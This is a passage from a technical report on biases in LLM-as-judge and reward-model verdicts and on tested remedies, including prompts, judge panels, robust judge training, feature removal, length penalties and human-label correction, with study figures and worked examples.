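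The experiment would need many questions and repeated training runs. With 550 questions and one answer to each, chance could produce a difference of about 6 percentage points between two models that each support the policy half the time. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the shift shared by both runs in a pair varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect of the judge's trait, so a single pair of runs could easily give a misleading result.

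A second version could use only everyday requests, such as those for recipes or computer code, where neither answer takes a moral or political position. If the models' values still diverged, developers couldn't prevent the problem by removing pairs with opposing opinions from the training data.

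## Can judge bias be corrected before it reaches the trained model?

Developers can try to correct a judge's bias by changing its prompt, the choice of judges, how the judge is trained, the reward or the labels. A remedy that improves the judge's verdicts may still fail when those verdicts are used to train another model, so the table shows what researchers tested each remedy on.

| Remedy | What researchers tested |
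|---|---|
| Debiasing prompts | Verdicts of five judges |
| Panels of judges | Verdicts, and a trained model with 4 billion parameters |
| Judges trained against bias | Verdicts |
| Removing a feature inside the reward model | Rewards, and the choice of the best of 64 answers |
| Penalty for length | Trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters |
| Correction with human labels | Trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly with simulated judge errors |

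No human raters evaluated the trained models in these tests. The researchers used other language models, a sentiment classifier or questions with known answers.

### Better prompts

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a bare prompt. The table gives four of the methods' agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs, with ties included. The combined method asks the judge for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, and shows it each pair in both orders.

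| Judge | Bare prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Claude, which had started lowest, gained the most, at 11.5 points. The best result, 71.0%, came from the cheaper Gemini model, which cost about a tenth of a cent per verdict. Soumik reports in one place that three gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but in another that two do. Both counts include the gains from the combined method for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

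The gains don't carry over to every task. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, a rubric lowered Llama's score from 66.5% to 58.5%, and the combined method lowered it to 53.5%. Reasoning alone raised Claude's score there from 74.0% to 87.0%.

A method can raise a judge's agreement without reducing its bias. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73. A model trained on the improved verdicts would still learn to add headings. Reasoning alone reduced Claude's markdown preference to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. No method reduced length bias in every judge.

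Soumik suggests giving all answers the same format before judging, but didn't test this. Using one format would stop a judge from rewarding markdown, even where headings help the reader.

### Panels of judges

A panel cancels out mistakes only if its judges make them on different pairs. Suppose three judges each pick the worse answer in 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in only 10.4% of pairs. If half of each judge's mistakes fall on the same pairs, because all three prefer a longer but worse answer, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong in 13.1% of pairs. That is still fewer than a single judge, but the preference for longer answers now accounts for 76% of the mistakes, compared with 50% for each judge alone.

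Majority voting can strengthen a shared preference. If each judge independently picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a majority of three judges picks it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Averaging the votes into a soft label would keep the rate at 60%.

On *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges made many of the same errors, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues got a similar result when they used two judges for the reward in rubric training. Averaging the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, while training with each judge alone produced models that scored 0.296 and 0.338.

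They then added two rules. The first gives more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the method uses the probabilities that the judge assigned to the five numbers to calculate

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the rating)

Suppose one judge gives a 90% chance to a 4 and 10% to a 5, while the other gives 50% each to 1 and 5. Their average ratings are 4.1 and 3, and their weights are 0.92 and 0.20. The weighted average is 3.9, compared with 3.55 for a plain average. The second rule excludes an answer from training if the two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, which was 30%, or 1.2 points, in the medical runs.

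With both rules, a panel of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced a model that scored 0.364 on HealthBench, compared with 0.339 with the best single judge. Confidence weighting alone gave 0.330. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, the scores were 0.412 with the panel and 0.406 with the single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The medical gain may be partly due to chance. In a test of the second rule with the first pair of judges, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273. There is no obvious reason for such a large drop, so scores probably vary considerably between training runs. The HealthBench confidence intervals don't include this variation because they reflect only the choice of prompts. GPT-4o-mini also graded the models it had helped to train, although a judge from another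 company ranked the panel first too.

The second rule can't remove a bias that both judges share, because they don't disagree about the answers it affects. Training with either DeepSeek-V3.1 or GPT-4o-mini as the only judge had more than doubled the length of answers, so there is little reason to expect a panel of the two to prevent this increase. Liu, Harrington and colleagues add that the rule could discard an answer in which only one judge noticed a safety problem.

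### Judges trained against bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges and reward models for up to 12 biases. To test for authority bias, for example, they used a language model to add citations to the worse answer in a pair and remove them from the better one. They measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after such a change.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 10.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 35.2%. Four language models trained specifically as judges had rates from 23.9% to 42.4%, no better than two small general-purpose models (22.2% and 26.9%). Ordinary judge training therefore doesn't seem to protect against bias.

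However, this measure counts instability as bias. The changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but also 291 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they turned 1,087 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 118 wrong verdicts into correct ones, and accuracy fell by about 22 points.

Zhou and colleagues train a more robust judge by generating rejected answers that contain one of these features, so that a judge relying on the feature picks the wrong answer. Judges that write out verdicts learn from these pairs through reinforcement learning, while reward models learn through contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matched examples apart. Zhou and colleagues report that this training reduces bias and largely preserves general accuracy.

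A judge trained this way could overcorrect. If citations appeared only in the worse answers, the judge could get every training pair right by penalising citations. The training data also need pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge in three stages. It first learned from example verdicts to follow rubrics. DPO then taught it to prefer sound verdicts over biased ones when the order, length, format or source of the answers changed. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for scoring individual answers consistently with its pairwise choices.

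On PandaLM, a separate test set, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. It still reached 75.7% without the second stage, which targets bias, so most of the improvement came from learning to judge more accurately and consistently. The agreement rate doesn't show how much any particular bias fell.

### Removing a feature from a reward model

Some reward models have been overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues tested five on mathematics problems, giving them a wrong answer and a correct answer that was either concise or wordy. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised wordy answers and more often chose a concise wrong answer when the correct one was wordy.

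Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a reward. The researchers average these lists over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for wordiness. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

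corrected h = h − (h · p) × p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h · p is 3 and the corrected h is (0, 4), so the reward can no longer depend on h's first number.

In a test of the method, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate of the chosen answers improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the models' bias against hedging and, for three of them, their bias toward certain answer positions.

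The correction didn't work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced their preference for agreeing with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues also classify reward models' preference for certain language models' phrasing as resistant to this method. They measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models, compared with the other nine. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for at least one language model. Part of this could reflect quality, if answers in a certain model's style tend to be better. Otherwise, training could raise the reward by making the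 trained model sound more like another model.

### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one feature in the reward can redirect training to a related feature, an effect they call reward bias substitution. For example, reward models already tend to score hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" lower, and hedges also make an answer longer. A length penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the reward for a 20-token hedge by a further 1.6 points, so a developer who only wanted to discourage padding also discourages the model from expressing doubt.

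The length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO at three penalty strengths, with four runs at each. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
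| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU nor the model's tendency to give in to users' suggestions changed significantly.

The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence made the model less accurate. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact, which would be a direct effect of the penalty rather than a substitution. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the loss of accuracy. But a developer who measured only length and MMLU would have counted the run as a success. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also shortened their model's answers with a length penalty, and its HealthBench score rose, but an overall score doesn't indicate whether the penalty changed confidence.

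Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the tester knows each answer's true quality. In the proof, they keep the reward, the correction and the test set the same and change only the starting model. Training then moves towards different answers for each starting model, so the same correction can help one model and harm another.

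A length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025 reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt. In comparisons of that kind on AlpacaEval, the four strongest of five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the earlier bias toward longer answers.

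Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two starting models or to select answers from them, then checking the results for at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Removing a feature requires knowing which feature to remove. Xia and colleagues instead use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's overall error, whatever its cause. The judge labels a large set of pairs, and both the judge and people label a small one. The corrected training loss for DPO is

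average loss on the AI labels − average of [weight × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the human label)]

Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which is high when the model's preferences contradict a label. The second average, taken over the small set, estimates how much the judge's errors distort the first.

The same idea works for a simple preference rate. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer in 60%. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs, in which people pick the longer answer 250 times (50%) and the judge 300 times (60%). The correction subtracts this 10-point difference from the judge's 60% on the 10,000 pairs, which leaves 50%. Adding the 500 human labels to the AI labels instead gives (6,000 + 250) ÷ 10,500, or 59.5%, because it doesn't use the difference between human and judge labels on the same pairs. At 59.5%, the trained model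 in the earlier worked example with a weak KL penalty (t = 0.1) would still write long answers 98% of the time.

The corrected rate is still uncertain. If the judge and people disagree on 100 of the 500 shared pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, only slightly smaller than the 4.4 points from the human labels alone. A rate of 54% would still produce long answers 83% of the time at t = 0.1. More human labels, or a judge that disagrees with people less often, would reduce the margin.

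The method depends on several assumptions:

- **Human labels are the standard.** It removes only the judge's departure from people, so any bias they share remains.
- **The two sets are comparable.** If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, the weights must correct for how likely each answer was under each model. These weights can become enormous. If each token in a 200-token answer is just 5% more likely under one model, the weight for that answer is about 17,000. Having people label a random sample of the judge's own pairs avoids this, because every weight is then 1.
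- **Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula.** Xia and colleagues also offer a version based on identity preference optimisation, which doesn't need this assumption.

The table shows their test results for the DPO version. In the first three rows, the AI labels are the randomly flipped ones described earlier, and a fifth of the pairs also have correct labels. In the last row, a small Qwen model acted as the judge and a larger one stood in for human raters. The figures are win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

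| Task | Labels mixed | Labels corrected by the method | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak model as the judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the loss in the first three rows, but random flips don't favour any kind of answer, so these rows don't test whether it can remove a systematic bias. The last row is more realistic because the small model's errors may be systematic. However, the larger model both supplied the "human" labels and scored the results, so even this test doesn't show whether the method would bring a trained model closer to what people prefer.
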